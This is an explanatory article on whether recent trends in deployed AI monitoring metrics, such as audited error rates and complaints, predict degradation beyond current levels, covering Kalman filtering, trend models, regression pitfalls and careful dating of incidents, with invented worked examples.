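# Levels and trends in AI monitoring metrics: testing whether recent change adds early warning of degradation

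## The question: does recent change warn of trouble that the current value misses?

Organisations that deploy an AI system normally keep checking whether it is getting worse. Every day or week they recompute a set of monitoring metrics, such as the share of outputs that reviewers mark as wrong or the number of user complaints. The latest value of each metric is the obvious thing to check, but it is less clear whether the metric's recent change adds any information beyond that value.

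Suppose reviewers found errors this week in 6% of the answers from each of two customer-service assistants built on language models. The first assistant's error rate has been about 6% for two months. The second's was 4% a month ago and has risen since. Is the second at greater risk of a serious failure in the coming weeks? It may be, because whatever raised its error rate may still be acting. But part of the rise may be due to chance in which answers the reviewers drew, or the cause may already have had its full effect. For instance, a new product line that brings harder questions can raise an assistant's error rate to a new level, where it then stays.

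### What operators watch, and how the usual alarm works

Monitoring covers a good deal more than errors. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) numbered AI 800-4, drew on three workshops with more than 250 participants and on 87 papers. They sort monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. The metrics that matter most for early warning come mainly from the first four:

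- Audited quality. Reviewers, or a second model, grade a sample of outputs, and the error rate is the share that fail.
- Input and output drift. A drift score measures how far recent inputs or outputs lie from those of a reference period, the stretch of past readings that the operator treats as normal.
- Complaints and other user feedback.
- Latency (the time a response takes), along with cost and failed requests.
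- Safety flags, which count outputs that a filter marks as harmful or against policy.

Audited quality is the closest of these to what the operator cares about, but it is expensive to measure. Grading an output requires a label, meaning a verdict on the right answer, and labels come late. If a model predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days, nobody can score it for 30 days. Rao and colleagues quote a paper on digital health in which labels are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a review of 94 academic and industry sources, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) add that acting on a warning can prevent a label from being collected, because nobody learns what would have happened if staff had not stepped in.

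Operators therefore rely on substitutes. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of 136 studies by largely the same group, describes drift in inputs and predictions as the usual one when labels are missing. But inputs can shift without hurting performance. A model can also get worse while its inputs look the same, because the relation between inputs and correct answers has changed. The 2026 review found only two sources that monitor this change, known as concept drift.

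Whatever the metric, the usual alarm compares its current value with a fixed line. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025), in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, a review of how medical AI systems degrade, write the rule out. Where labels exist, the alarm sounds when

$$m_t < m_{\text{val}} - \delta$$

Here $m_t$ is performance measured in the current period, $m_{\text{val}}$ is performance on validation data, and $\delta$ is a margin chosen in advance. Where labels are missing, the alarm sounds when a drift score exceeds a preset threshold. Suppose both assistants had a 5% error rate in validation and the margin is two percentage points. The alarm then sounds above 7%, so at 6% it sounds for neither assistant, whatever their error rates were last month.

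A drift score measures change by comparing the present with the past, but the alarm uses only the score's current value. For prediction, that value is a level like any other. Looking at the trend in a drift score means checking whether the score itself has been going up.

The literature on monitoring practice does not settle whether the alarm would work better with a term for recent change. Participants in the NIST workshops asked for performance baselines and for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review. They also asked how often to monitor, and how to take a longitudinal view instead of reacting to incidents. Rao and colleagues record these as unsettled questions and cite no evidence that trends add anything to levels. The 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues lists nine techniques for detecting problems, including statistical tests, threshold checks and language models that grade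 outputs. Rate of change is not on the list, although a threshold on a slope would presumably count as a threshold check. The review reports no comparison of trends with levels.

That absence is weak evidence against trends, because hardly anyone has tested the alternatives properly either. Of the 78 sources in the 2026 review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 include no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled evaluations, and nine report evaluations in live production.

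### Warning before trouble starts, and noticing it afterwards

A metric's level is its value at the time of prediction, either the latest reading or an average of recent readings. A trend feature is a number that describes how the metric has changed over a recent window, such as a difference or a fitted slope. For the second assistant, this feature is a rise of two points over four weeks.

The operator wants to predict either a degradation or an incident. A degradation is a lasting fall in how well the system does its job. An incident is a recorded event in which the system caused or nearly caused harm, or failed badly enough to need intervention. Each has an onset, the time it began, which is often before anyone noticed.

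The horizon is the period after a prediction in which the onset of trouble counts as predicted. The lead time is the time between an alarm and the onset it warned of. With a four-week horizon, an alarm today counts as correct if trouble begins in three weeks, and its lead time is three weeks. If trouble instead begins in the sixth week, the alarm counts as false.

These definitions separate warning of a degradation before it starts from detecting one already under way. People often confuse the two, and a real case shows how easily this happens. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that worsened Claude models' answers in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August, when a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Users started to complain early in the month, but their reports were hard to tell from normal variation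 in feedback. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing misrouted many more requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. By late August the reports were frequent and persistent enough that the company opened an investigation. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes.

The growth in complaints was clearly useful here, since a trend in an easily collected metric picked up a fault that more formal measurements missed. But the complaints detected the fault only after it had begun. *Model output quality* (2025), on Anthropic's status page, dates the start of the fault to 5 August, about three weeks before the reports prompted an investigation. An analyst who cared only about the severe phase might instead set the onset at 29 August, and complaints from earlier in the month would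 then count as a possible warning. Whether the trend gave early warning therefore depends on which onset the analyst chooses and on whether the start of the fault is dated accurately. If a log held only the date of discovery, the same complaints would wrongly appear to have preceded the fault.

Some failures give no early warning. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026, traced a decline in the coding tool to three product changes, shipped on 4 March, 26 March and 16 April. Quality data from February could hardly have predicted a decline caused by changes that nobody had yet made. Trends are more likely to warn of slow decline, which Guan and colleagues distinguish from abrupt failure and say can go unnoticed without continuous monitoring.

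### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that trends predict incidents can mean that incidents tend to follow rising error rates, or that, among systems with the same current error rate, those whose rate has been rising go on to have incidents more often. Only the second meaning gives a reason to add a trend to an alarm that already uses the level.

The first claim can be true even if the second is false, because an assistant whose error rate has just risen is more likely than others to have a high rate now. The invented counts below illustrate this with 700 system-weeks, where a system-week is one row of data describing one system in one week. Each cell gives the number of system-weeks followed by an onset within four weeks.

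| Error rate now | Rising | Not rising |
|---|---|---|
| High | 15 of 150 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Low | 2 of 100 (2%) | 8 of 400 (2%) |
| All | 17 of 250 (6.8%) | 13 of 450 (2.9%) |

In the bottom row, the risk is more than twice as high when the error rate is rising, but in each row above, it is the same whether or not the rate is rising. Rising weeks look more dangerous overall only because the error rate was also high in most of them (150 of 250, compared with 50 of the 450 other weeks). An operator who already monitors the level would therefore gain nothing from the trend here. If the top row had shown 18 of 150 (12%) for rising weeks and 2 of 50 (4%) for the others, the trend would have added something, at least for assistants with high error rates. Such a gain is called incremental predictive value, the improvement in prediction from adding a feature to a baseline model, which is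 the predictor without that feature.

Sorting weeks into "high" and "low" throws away detail, since a rate of 6.1% may land in the same box as one of 9%. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, keeps the actual numbers. If $p$ is the probability of an onset within the horizon, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b \times \text{level} + c \times \text{trend}$$

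The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of an onset, and fitting the model means finding the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Suppose the fit gives $c = 0.3$ for each percentage point of rise. The two assistants have the same level, so they differ only in the last term, and the second has odds $e^{0.3 \times 2} \approx 1.8$ times those of the first. If the first has a 7% risk, the second has a risk of about 12%. If $c$ is zero, the recent rise makes no difference and both have the same risk. Dropping the last term gives the baseline model. The two models are nested, meaning that the larger contains every feature of the smaller. The second claim holds if the larger model predicts better on weeks that were not used in the fitting.

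The most common score for judging whether one model predicts better than another is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with an onset gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen case without one, with ties counted as half. Suppose two weeks with onsets scored 12% and 7%, and four weeks without scored 9%, 7%, 3% and 2%. Pairing each week that had an onset with each week without one gives eight pairs. The onset week scores higher in six and ties in one, so the AUC is 6.5/8, or about 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect ranking gives 1. A baseline model that uses only the current error rate must give the two assistants the same score. A useful trend would break such ties, and reorder near-ties, in the right direction more often than not.

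The AUC measures only how well a model ranks cases, so a model can have a high AUC even when its predicted probabilities are badly off. Guan and colleagues describe a study of seven models for acute kidney injury in which the ranking of patients held steady over nine years while the predicted risks drifted away from the actual rates.

### A running example

The following example uses invented data to illustrate the method. An organisation runs 24 assistants for 40 weeks, which gives 960 system-weeks. Every week, its reviewers audit 400 outputs from each assistant. The error rate is near 5%, so a typical audit finds about 20 errors. The organisation records 18 incidents over the 40 weeks.

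If the two assistants from the beginning belonged to this fleet, the second one's rise from 4% to 6% would be an increase from 16 errors to 24 in an audit of 400 outputs, and some of those eight extra errors may be due to chance. Reviewers grade 384,000 outputs over the 40 weeks, but fewer than 2 in 100 system-weeks contain the onset of an incident, so any claim that the trend adds information beyond the level has to rest on 18 events.

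## When a trend can carry information that the level does not

An audit of 400 outputs is an estimate of something nobody sees directly, namely the error rate that reviewers would find if they graded everything the assistant produced that week. Call this true rate the state, $\mu_t$ in week $t$, and the audited rate the reading, $y_t$. They differ by sampling error. When the true rate is 5%, the standard deviation of that error is

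$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{400}} \approx 0.0109$$

or 1.09 percentage points. A reading of 6% is therefore quite compatible with a true rate of 5%, or of 7%.

If the risk of an incident in any week depends on the state in that week, past readings can help only by sharpening the estimate of the current state or by showing where it is heading. How much a trend feature helps depends on how the state moves. Three simple models cover most of the possibilities: the state wanders at random, has a slope that lasts, or holds still and occasionally jumps.

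### A rate that wanders at random

Statisticians call this the local level model. Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, a set of lecture slides, writes it as

$$y_t = \mu_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \eta_t$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the sampling error, with standard deviation $s$, and $\eta_t$ is the week's movement in the true rate, with standard deviation $v$. Both average zero, and neither depends on the past. The true rate is as likely to fall next week as to rise, regardless of how it reached its current level.

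The best estimate of the state comes from the Kalman filter, which moves last week's estimate part of the way towards the new reading:

$$\hat\mu_t = \hat\mu_{t-1} + g\,(y_t - \hat\mu_{t-1})$$

The gain $g$ lies between 0 and 1. After enough weeks it settles at the value where $g^2/(1-g) = v^2/s^2$, so it is smaller when the readings are noisier and larger when the state moves faster. If the true rate in the running example moves by about half a point in a typical week ($v = 0.5$), the gain is about 0.37. Koopman expands the formula to show that the filtered level is a weighted sum of all readings so far, with positive weights that shrink as the readings age. In the example, the weights are 0.37, 0.23, 0.15 and so on.

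In this model the filtered level is sufficient, meaning that once it is known, the readings hold no further information about the future. Given all the readings, the state $h$ weeks from now is normally distributed around $\hat\mu_t$, with variance equal to the filter's error variance plus $hv^2$. Neither term depends on the readings, so with audits of constant size the variance is the same for every assistant. Two assistants with the same filtered level therefore have the same distribution of future error rates and the same risk, even if one has been climbing and the other has not. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* works through a similar 1960 result from the economist John Muth. For a random walk read with noise, an exponentially weighted average of past readings is the best linear forecast at any horizon.

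Suppose that, of the two assistants from the beginning, both at 6% this week, the steady one has been at 6% for two months, while the rising one was at 4% for a long time and then went to 4.5%, 5%, 5.5% and 6%. Under this model, the filtered level is 6.0% for the steady assistant and about 5.3% for the rising one. If the true rate is a random walk, the rising assistant is the safer of the two even though its readings have worsened, because its earlier readings are evidence that this week's 6% is partly bad luck.

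So recent change does add something to a single raw reading in this model. It adds nothing to a properly filtered one.

An operator can check the readings for this kind of behaviour. Koopman shows that successive changes in the reading have a correlation of $-1/(q+2)$, where $q = v^2/s^2$, and that changes further apart are uncorrelated. In the example, the correlation between successive changes is about −0.45. It is negative because an unlucky sample raises this week's change and lowers next week's by the same amount, so a rise tends to be followed by a fall.

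### A rate with a slope of its own

Some causes of decline keep working for months. Users may gradually bring harder questions, or the documents that an assistant searches may go out of date. The local linear trend model gives the state a slope, $\beta_t$, that carries over from week to week:

$$\mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \beta_t + \eta_t, \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t + \xi_t$$

The forecast for $h$ weeks ahead is now $\hat\mu_t + h\hat\beta_t$. Suppose two assistants both have a true rate of 6%, but one has a slope of half a percentage point per week and the other has a slope of zero. In four weeks their expected rates are 8% and 6%. Even a perfect measurement of the present level could not distinguish them, so the slope adds information. It adds more at longer horizons because it is multiplied by $h$.

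Both models have well-known counterparts in forecasting. OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing*, a textbook chapter, matches simple exponential smoothing to a model with only a level, and Holt's linear method to one with a level and a slope. Holt's method uses each new forecast error to correct both, and usually corrects the slope less. A slope can be estimated only if it changes slowly compared with the noise. In one worked example, *Introduction to Dynamic Linear Models for Time Series Analysis* (2019) sets the standard deviation of the slope's change per period at 0.01 and that of the reading error at 0.3.

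How long a slope lasts matters as much as how steep it is. A common refinement multiplies the slope by a damping factor $\phi$, between 0 and 1, at every step, so that the expected rise over $h$ weeks is

$$\hat\beta_t\,(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)$$

With a slope of half a point per week, the expected rise over four weeks is 2.0 points if $\phi = 1$, 1.2 points if $\phi = 0.8$ and 0.5 points if $\phi = 0.5$. Gardner and McKenzie, in *Damped trend exponential smoothing*, interpret $\phi$ as the probability that a series keeps its present slope in each period rather than switching to an unrelated one. Damped forecasts are the best possible for such a series, and a slope lasts $\phi/(1-\phi)$ periods on average. That is four weeks for $\phi = 0.8$ but only one week for $\phi = 0.5$, which makes the slope of little use to an operator who needs to forecast four weeks ahead.

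Experience with ordinary time series suggests that trends often don't last. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) tested damping on 1,001 series and found that it beat straight-line extrapolation, particularly at long lead times. Those series were not AI metrics, and a trend with a known slow cause may well last longer. One can again check the readings for a lasting slope, which makes changes several weeks apart correlate positively, whereas under the random walk that correlation is zero.

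### A stable rate broken by jumps

Now suppose that the true rate stays at 4% until something breaks, and then moves at once to 6% and stays there. Each week the break happens with the same small probability, whatever the readings have been. Up to that week the readings are a constant plus sampling error, so their level and slope have no connection with when the break will come. Nothing that an operator computes from this metric can warn of the jump. The decline in Claude Code's quality after three product changes was of this kind, and a calendar of planned releases would have told an operator more about its timing than any error rate. (Some systems do fluctuate more as they approach an abrupt change, but that is a trend in the variance of a metric and this model rules it out.)

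After the jump, a trend feature can mislead. Weekly readings of 4%, 4%, 6% and 6% have a fitted slope of 0.8 percentage points per week. Extending that slope predicts a further rise of 3.2 points over the next four weeks, but the metric stays at 6%. If incidents are more common at 6%, the level is the better guide because it stays high for as long as the added risk lasts. The slope returns to zero once the window has moved past the jump, even though the risk has not changed.

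The history of readings is still useful for deciding which ones to discard. Two weeks after the jump, the filter with gain 0.37 would estimate the true rate at only 5.2%, because it still averages in readings from before the jump. Averaging only the readings since the jump gives 6%.

Few operators have published data detailed enough to tell these models apart, but Zhang and Esposito (2026) come close in *Reliability of AI Agents*. They fitted the random-walk model to a voice-and-video agent that conducts job interviews, using reviewers' scores for 2,611 recordings in 14 roughly fortnightly batches. They then let the state jump freely at chosen dates and measured how much week-to-week movement was left. Without jumps, the movement in a composite quality index had a standard deviation of 0.075 per week (in units of the index's standard deviation). Allowing jumps at the three software releases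 barely changed the estimate, to 0.086. When they also allowed for a step in late May that no logged release explained, the estimate fell to zero, so a few steps could account for essentially all the movement in the index.

The same agent's rate of critical failures behaved differently, moving by 0.93 percentage points in a typical week. After allowing for the same jumps, 0.67 points remained, though that remainder could have been chance. Two metrics from one system may therefore need different models. Fourteen batches are too few to settle this, and the upper limit for the index's remaining movement was 0.151, twice the original estimate. A sustained slope can also reverse. The smoothed failure rate climbed from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, nearly 0.6 points per week, and then fell steadily to 2.5% by August.

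### What noise costs a trend

Even when the true rate has a lasting slope, the operator has to estimate that slope from noisy readings, and a change is harder to measure than a level. The difference between two weekly readings contains two independent sampling errors, whose variances add to $2s^2$. The difference therefore has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2}$, or 1.54 points in the running example, which is larger than most weekly changes anyone would hope to detect.

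A slope fitted through several readings does better. The least-squares slope weights each reading by its distance from the middle of the window. Its variance, as *Properties of Regression Coefficient Estimators* derives for independent readings, is the variance of one reading divided by the sum of squared distances. For $k$ equally spaced weekly readings that sum is $k(k^2-1)/12$, which gives

$$\text{variance of the slope} = \frac{12\,s^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

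With four readings, the squared distances are 2.25, 0.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which sum to 5, so the slope's standard error is $1.09/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.49 points per week. A true rise of half a point per week, which would take an assistant from 4% to 6% in a month, is about one standard error. In a fleet of 24 assistants whose true rates never moved, three or four would show an upward four-week slope at least that steep in any given week.

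Because of the cube in the denominator, lengthening the window greatly reduces the variance of the slope. Doubling every audit to 800 outputs halves that variance, but doubling the window from four readings to eight divides it by 8.4. The same arithmetic applies to studies that track people over time. Vidal-Piñeiro, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of structural brain change in cognitively healthy adult samples*, found that two-year studies of brain scans needed about 2.7 times as many participants as four-year studies for comparable statistical power. Adding scans within the same period helped much less.

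The reliability of measured slopes is the share of their variance that comes from real differences in slope. If the true slopes of the 24 assistants vary with a standard deviation of 0.25 points per week, reliability is 21% for four-week slopes and 69% for eight-week slopes.

The price of a longer window is delay:

| Weekly readings in the window | Error of the slope (points per week) | Weeks until a new steady slope shows in full |
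|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.54 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 7 |
| 12 | 0.09 | 11 |

If a flat rate starts to climb by half a point per week, then after three weeks the four-reading slope averages 0.5 and the eight-reading slope only 0.20. Relative to noise, the longer window is still no worse, since 0.20 is 1.2 of its standard errors and 0.5 is 1.0 of the shorter window's. But it understates the speed of the climb when speed matters most, and it takes seven weeks to return to zero after the climb stops. For an operator with a four-week horizon, a 12-week slope may describe a problem that has already ended.

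Smoothing a level involves the same tradeoff. UCSD MPLab gives the lag of an exponential smoother as $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ periods, where $\alpha$ is the weight on the newest reading, and matches it to a plain average of $n$ readings by setting $\alpha = 2/(n+1)$. The filter with gain 0.37 thus behaves like an average of four or five weeks and lags by about 1.7 weeks. If a rate climbs steadily by half a point per week, the filter's estimate ends up almost 0.9 points too low. A slope feature helps in such a case partly by correcting for this lag.

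All these errors assume that sampling is the only source of noise. Zhang and Esposito split an observed change into the true change, the change due to different raters, and sampling error. In their data, the change due to different raters was large. A stricter reviewer joined in May, which kept the raw index almost flat while the agent improved.

### A level and a change are two levels

It is tempting to fit the logistic model with a level and a recent change, find that the change has a statistically significant coefficient, and conclude that worsening predicts trouble. That conclusion does not follow. Write $L(t)$ for the reading in week $t$, $b_1$ for the coefficient on the level and $b_2$ for the coefficient on the change. Then

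$$b_1 L(t) + b_2\,[L(t) - L(t-1)] = (b_1 + b_2)\,L(t) - b_2\,L(t-1)$$

A model that uses this week's level and the change since last week makes the same predictions as one that uses this week's level and last week's level. A significant $b_2$ therefore means only that last week's reading improves the prediction, which it may do for either of the reasons given at the start of the section.

The sign of $b_2$ shows which reason dominates. If the true rate wanders at random, averaging in last week's reading cancels some noise, and the filter gives every reading a positive weight. The weight on $L(t-1)$ is $-b_2$, so $b_2$ is negative. Among assistants with the same reading this week, those that have just risen to it are then at lower risk. An operator who looked only at the p-value and built an alarm for rising rates would be treating a sign of lower risk as a warning.

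If slopes persist, they push $b_2$ the other way. How the two effects combine can be worked out for the simplest case, in which the operator has only two readings and no other knowledge of the assistant's usual rate. Let the true slopes be constant and vary among assistants around zero with standard deviation $d$. The observed change is then the sum of the slope, the week's random movement and this week's sampling error, minus last week's sampling error, so its variance is $d^2 + v^2 + 2s^2$. On average, a fraction $d^2/(d^2+v^2+2s^2)$ of any observed change is real slope, and the forecast should add $h$ times that. A fraction $s^2/(d^2+v^2+2s^2)$ is sampling error in the latest reading, which the forecast should take off. For every point of observed change, the best forecast of the state $h$ weeks ahead therefore moves away from the latest reading by

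$$\frac{h d^2 - s^2}{d^2 + v^2 + 2s^2}$$

If the risk model is linear in the forecast rate, this is also the ratio $b_2/b_1$. With no persistent slopes ($d = 0$) and $v = 0.5$, it is −0.45, the same as Koopman's correlation. With slopes that are typically half a point per week in size, no random movement and a four-week horizon, it is −0.07. In this second case, every assistant has a lasting slope that affects the outcome, but the regression coefficient on the weekly change would be close to zero because the effects of noise and persistence happen to almost cancel.

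Suppose the operator of the same fleet switches to better features, with the average of the last four readings as the level and the four-week slope as the trend. In the same case, each point per week of measured slope should raise the four-week forecast by 2.8 points. A weak result for a one-week difference is therefore poor evidence against trends in general.

A positive trend coefficient is evidence of a persistent trend only if the baseline already includes a well-filtered level. A four-week average lags the true rate, and if that rate follows a random walk, the newest readings should get more weight than the average gives them. A slope feature adds that weight, so its coefficient is positive even though the true rate has no persistent slope.

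### Systems that start from the same point

Sometimes the data cannot separate level from slope at all. If every system starts at the same error rate and each then climbs at its own steady speed, the level after $T$ weeks is the common start plus $T$ times the slope. Ranking the systems by level and ranking them by slope give the same order. When the starting rates differ with standard deviation $a$, independently of the slopes, the correlation between level and slope is

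$$\frac{T d}{\sqrt{a^2 + T^2 d^2}}$$

The correlation between current level and slope is 0.71 if starting points vary as much as the subsequent climbs, and 0.95 if they vary a third as much. At 0.95, the standard error of the slope's coefficient in a linear regression is about three times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated, and small chance variations in the data can flip the coefficient's sign. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from a reinforcement-learning experiment, in which level and slope correlated at 0.988 and the slope's coefficient, given the level, was negative.

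Assistants that do different jobs will usually start at widely different rates. Level and trend are more likely to carry overlapping information when an organisation launches many copies of one model together, after all of them have passed the same test. This overlap need not make predictions worse, because either feature can substitute for the other, but the two coefficients can't be interpreted separately.

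Sampling noise causes a milder overlap. The latest reading is also used to calculate the slope, so its sampling error raises or lowers both. Even in a fleet whose true rates are all equal and constant, the latest reading and the four-week slope correlate at 0.67. The four-week average and the four-week slope do not correlate, because the slope's weights add up to zero. Using the four-week average as the level therefore removes this overlap, but that level is a week and a half out of date.

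### Conditions that favour each feature

The table assumes weekly readings and a horizon of a few weeks. Two of its rows cover cases slightly beyond the three models. In one, the system drifts back to its usual error rate after a disturbance, so a recent rise tends to reverse. In the other, the change itself can be dangerous, for example when staff have decided how much to check an assistant's answers based on its old error rate.

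| Condition | Feature to prefer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The true rate wanders and readings are noisy | Filtered level | It holds everything the readings reveal about the future |
| The true rate wanders and audits are very large | Latest reading | There is little noise to average out |
| Slopes last at least as long as the horizon and differ between systems by more than their measurement error | Level and a slope over several weeks | The future rate depends on both |
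| Slopes last, but the operator has only a few noisy readings | Level, until more readings arrive | Noise hides the slope and can reverse its coefficient |
| The rate is stable between releases and jumps at some of them | Average since the last jump, with the release calendar | The metric gives no sign before a jump, and a slope overshoots after it |
| The rate returns to its usual value after a disturbance | Filtered level and the system's own long-run average | A recent rise is likely to reverse |
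| All systems started at the same rate | Either level or slope | The two rank the systems almost identically |
| Change is harmful in itself | Level and recent change | Risk differs between systems with the same true rate |

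## Building the data: outcomes, prediction times and comparable readings

To test whether trends add early warning in a real fleet, an operator has to turn its logs into a table with one row for each system-week. Each row holds what the operator knew about one assistant at the end of that week and a label for whether an incident began in the next four weeks. The operator should define the incidents first, then date them, then fix the horizon and the prediction times, and compute trend features last, because another order makes it easy to build the answer into the data by accident.

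### Defining and dating incidents

Whoever decides which failures count as incidents should work from a written rule, without seeing the metrics. If they can see the error-rate chart, a borderline failure after a month of rising errors will look more serious than the same failure after a flat month. The trend will then predict incidents partly because it influenced which failures were counted.

The rule also has to stay the same throughout. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a web page from the US road-safety regulator, describes the crash reports that makers of automated vehicles must file. On 16 June 2025 the regulator added a property-damage threshold for reporting less severe crashes involving automated driving systems, so a lower count after that date does not necessarily mean the vehicles are safer. One crash can also produce several reports, so counting reports instead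 of crashes would give that crash extra weight. The regulator links these reports with a shared incident number.

Each incident needs two dates, one for when it began and one for when somebody noticed it. NHTSA warns that the timing of its reports depends on when the manufacturer learns of a crash, not when the crash happened. The invented log below illustrates the problem with using the date of discovery. A fault in one assistant begins in week 24, and staff notice it in week 26.

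| Week | Audited error rate | Label using onset | Label using discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.00% | Positive | Negative |
| 21 | 4.75% | Positive | Negative |
| 22 | 5.25% | Positive | Positive |
| 23 | 5.00% | Positive | Positive |
| 24 | 7.50% | Dropped | Positive |
| 25 | 8.00% | Dropped | Positive |
| 26 | 8.25% | Dropped | Dropped |

When weeks are labelled by incident onset, the error rate is flat in all four positive weeks, so the metric gave no warning. Two of the four positive weeks have a high error rate that had recently risen if the labels use the discovery date instead, and a model would learn from them that rises predict incidents. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a tutorial on hospital data, describes the same mistake in predictions made too close to the event, where strong features detect something staff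 already know about instead of predicting it.

Real incidents can be hard to separate. Anthropic traced a decline in Claude Code to three product changes, but it looked to users like one broad, inconsistent problem. A log with a single entry for "quality decline" would omit two of the onsets. In a log with three entries, only the first onset could have four clean weeks before it, because the second change arrived while the first was still in force, and the third came only six days after the second fix on 10 April.

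Where nobody can date an onset exactly, the operator can record the earliest and latest plausible dates and run the analysis with both. Some cases have to be excluded. Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, used intensive-care records to set up a task of predicting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection. He excluded 426 hospital stays that already carried the sepsis label in their first recorded hour, because the data did not show when the illness began.

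### Fixing prediction times and using only what was known

Let $T$ be the week of onset, $t$ the week of the prediction and $h$ the horizon. The label is positive if $t < T \le t + h$. The model then estimates the risk that *Multi-Omics and Digital Biomarkers for Dynamic Cardiometabolic Risk Prediction* writes for patients as

$$P(t < T \le t + h \mid T > t,\ H_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is everything known by week $t$. The condition $T > t$ means that the incident has not yet begun, so the log above omits week 24 onwards.

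Predictions should follow a timetable set in advance, such as every Friday for every assistant. Comparing the highest risk score in the month before each incident with the scores of assistants that had no incident depends on knowing when the incident happened. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* explains why this tends to inflate measured performance. Each patient with sepsis gets the highest score from a short window before the event, and false alarms outside that window are not counted.

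The features need as much care as the labels. *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* (2026), on predicting students' results from their online activity, requires the analyst to delete every record dated after the prediction time from all source tables before computing any totals or averages.

A prediction can use a result only from the date it became available. In Zhang and Esposito's study of the interviewing agent, the reviewer signed off on half of the recordings in a batch about seven days or more after the interview. If the audits in the running example took a week to grade, the newest reading available on Friday would describe the previous week's outputs, and a table that used the current week's reading would give the model information a week too early.

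Smoothing causes a less obvious version of the problem, because a smoother uses later readings as well as past ones, while a filter uses only past ones. The spring rise in the interviewing agent's critical failures comes from a smoothed path, so nobody could have seen exactly that curve in May. The curve describes the past well but would be an unfair predictor. Centred moving averages have the same fault, as do standardised scores whose mean and standard deviation come from the whole 40 weeks.

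Predictions made near the end of the record have incomplete follow-up. A prediction made in week 38 has only two weeks of follow-up, so the absence of a recorded incident does not show that the next four weeks were free of incidents. In his stricter comparisons, Hendel required complete follow-up before treating an hour as negative. In the running example, that rule removes the rows for weeks 37 to 40, or 96 of the 960. Keeping the positive rows from those weeks while dropping the others would overstate the risk at the end of the period. Survival models can instead use partial follow-up by treating it as censored, meaning that the onset, if any, comes after the last observation.

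An assistant that has had an incident shouldn't go back into the data table as soon as staff fix it. Its error rate might fall from 8% to 5% in a week, and an eight-week slope would reflect that repair until the window contained only readings taken after the fix. The operator can wait until then to add the assistant back.

### Computing the trend features

The table below compares several ways to turn recent readings into one number. Each feature uses eight weekly audits of 400 outputs from an assistant with an error rate near 5%. The table converts each feature into the steady weekly rise in the error rate that it implies, so that all of them are on one scale. The last column shows how much of a new rise each feature registers two weeks after the rise starts.

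| Trend feature | Calculation | Chance error (points per week) | Share of a new climb shown after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Latest reading minus the reading seven weeks earlier | 0.22 | 29% |
| Least-squares slope | Best-fitting straight line through all eight | 0.17 | 23% |
| Later half minus earlier half | Average of the last four minus average of the first four | 0.19 | 19% |
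| Short minus long average | Average of the last two minus average of all eight | 0.22 | 38% |

The least-squares slope is the most precise for a steady climb. The short average minus the long one reacts faster, because it gives most of the weight to the two newest readings. Even allowing for its larger error, it is the best of the four at detecting a climb that began two weeks ago. The slope therefore suits an operator concerned about trouble that builds over months, while the difference between averages is better for trouble that builds over a few weeks.

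A standardised change divides any of these by the movement expected from chance, which helps when systems have very different error rates. A rise of two percentage points between successive audits of 400 outputs each is 1.3 standard errors for an assistant with a 5% error rate, but only 0.7 for one with a 20% error rate. Some analysts instead estimate the divisor from each system's own history, but a few weeks with unusually little variation can then make an ordinary fluctuation look very large.

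The operator first needs to decide how to handle missing audits. If a gap is filled with the previous reading, the week-on-week difference becomes exactly zero, and an assistant that nobody checked looks the same in the data as one that held steady.

The operator should choose one feature and one window before looking at the incidents. Four features with four window lengths give 16 candidates. If none had any real value and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% significance test would be 56%. The candidates overlap, so the true chance is lower, but still well above 5%. Bu and colleagues chose the window for their slope using a first set of training runs, and the slope scored lower on later sets from the same task.

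The window's length also affects how many incidents remain in the analysis. An eight-week slope cannot be computed before week 8, so an incident that begins by then has no usable row before it. If onsets were spread evenly over the 40 weeks, this would remove three or four of the 18 incidents, unless the operator has readings from before the study. A four-week window would remove about two.

### Eighteen incidents are still eighteen incidents

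With a four-week horizon, each incident can make four rows positive, one for each of the preceding Fridays. The table may therefore contain as many as 72 positive rows, even though the fleet had only 18 incidents.

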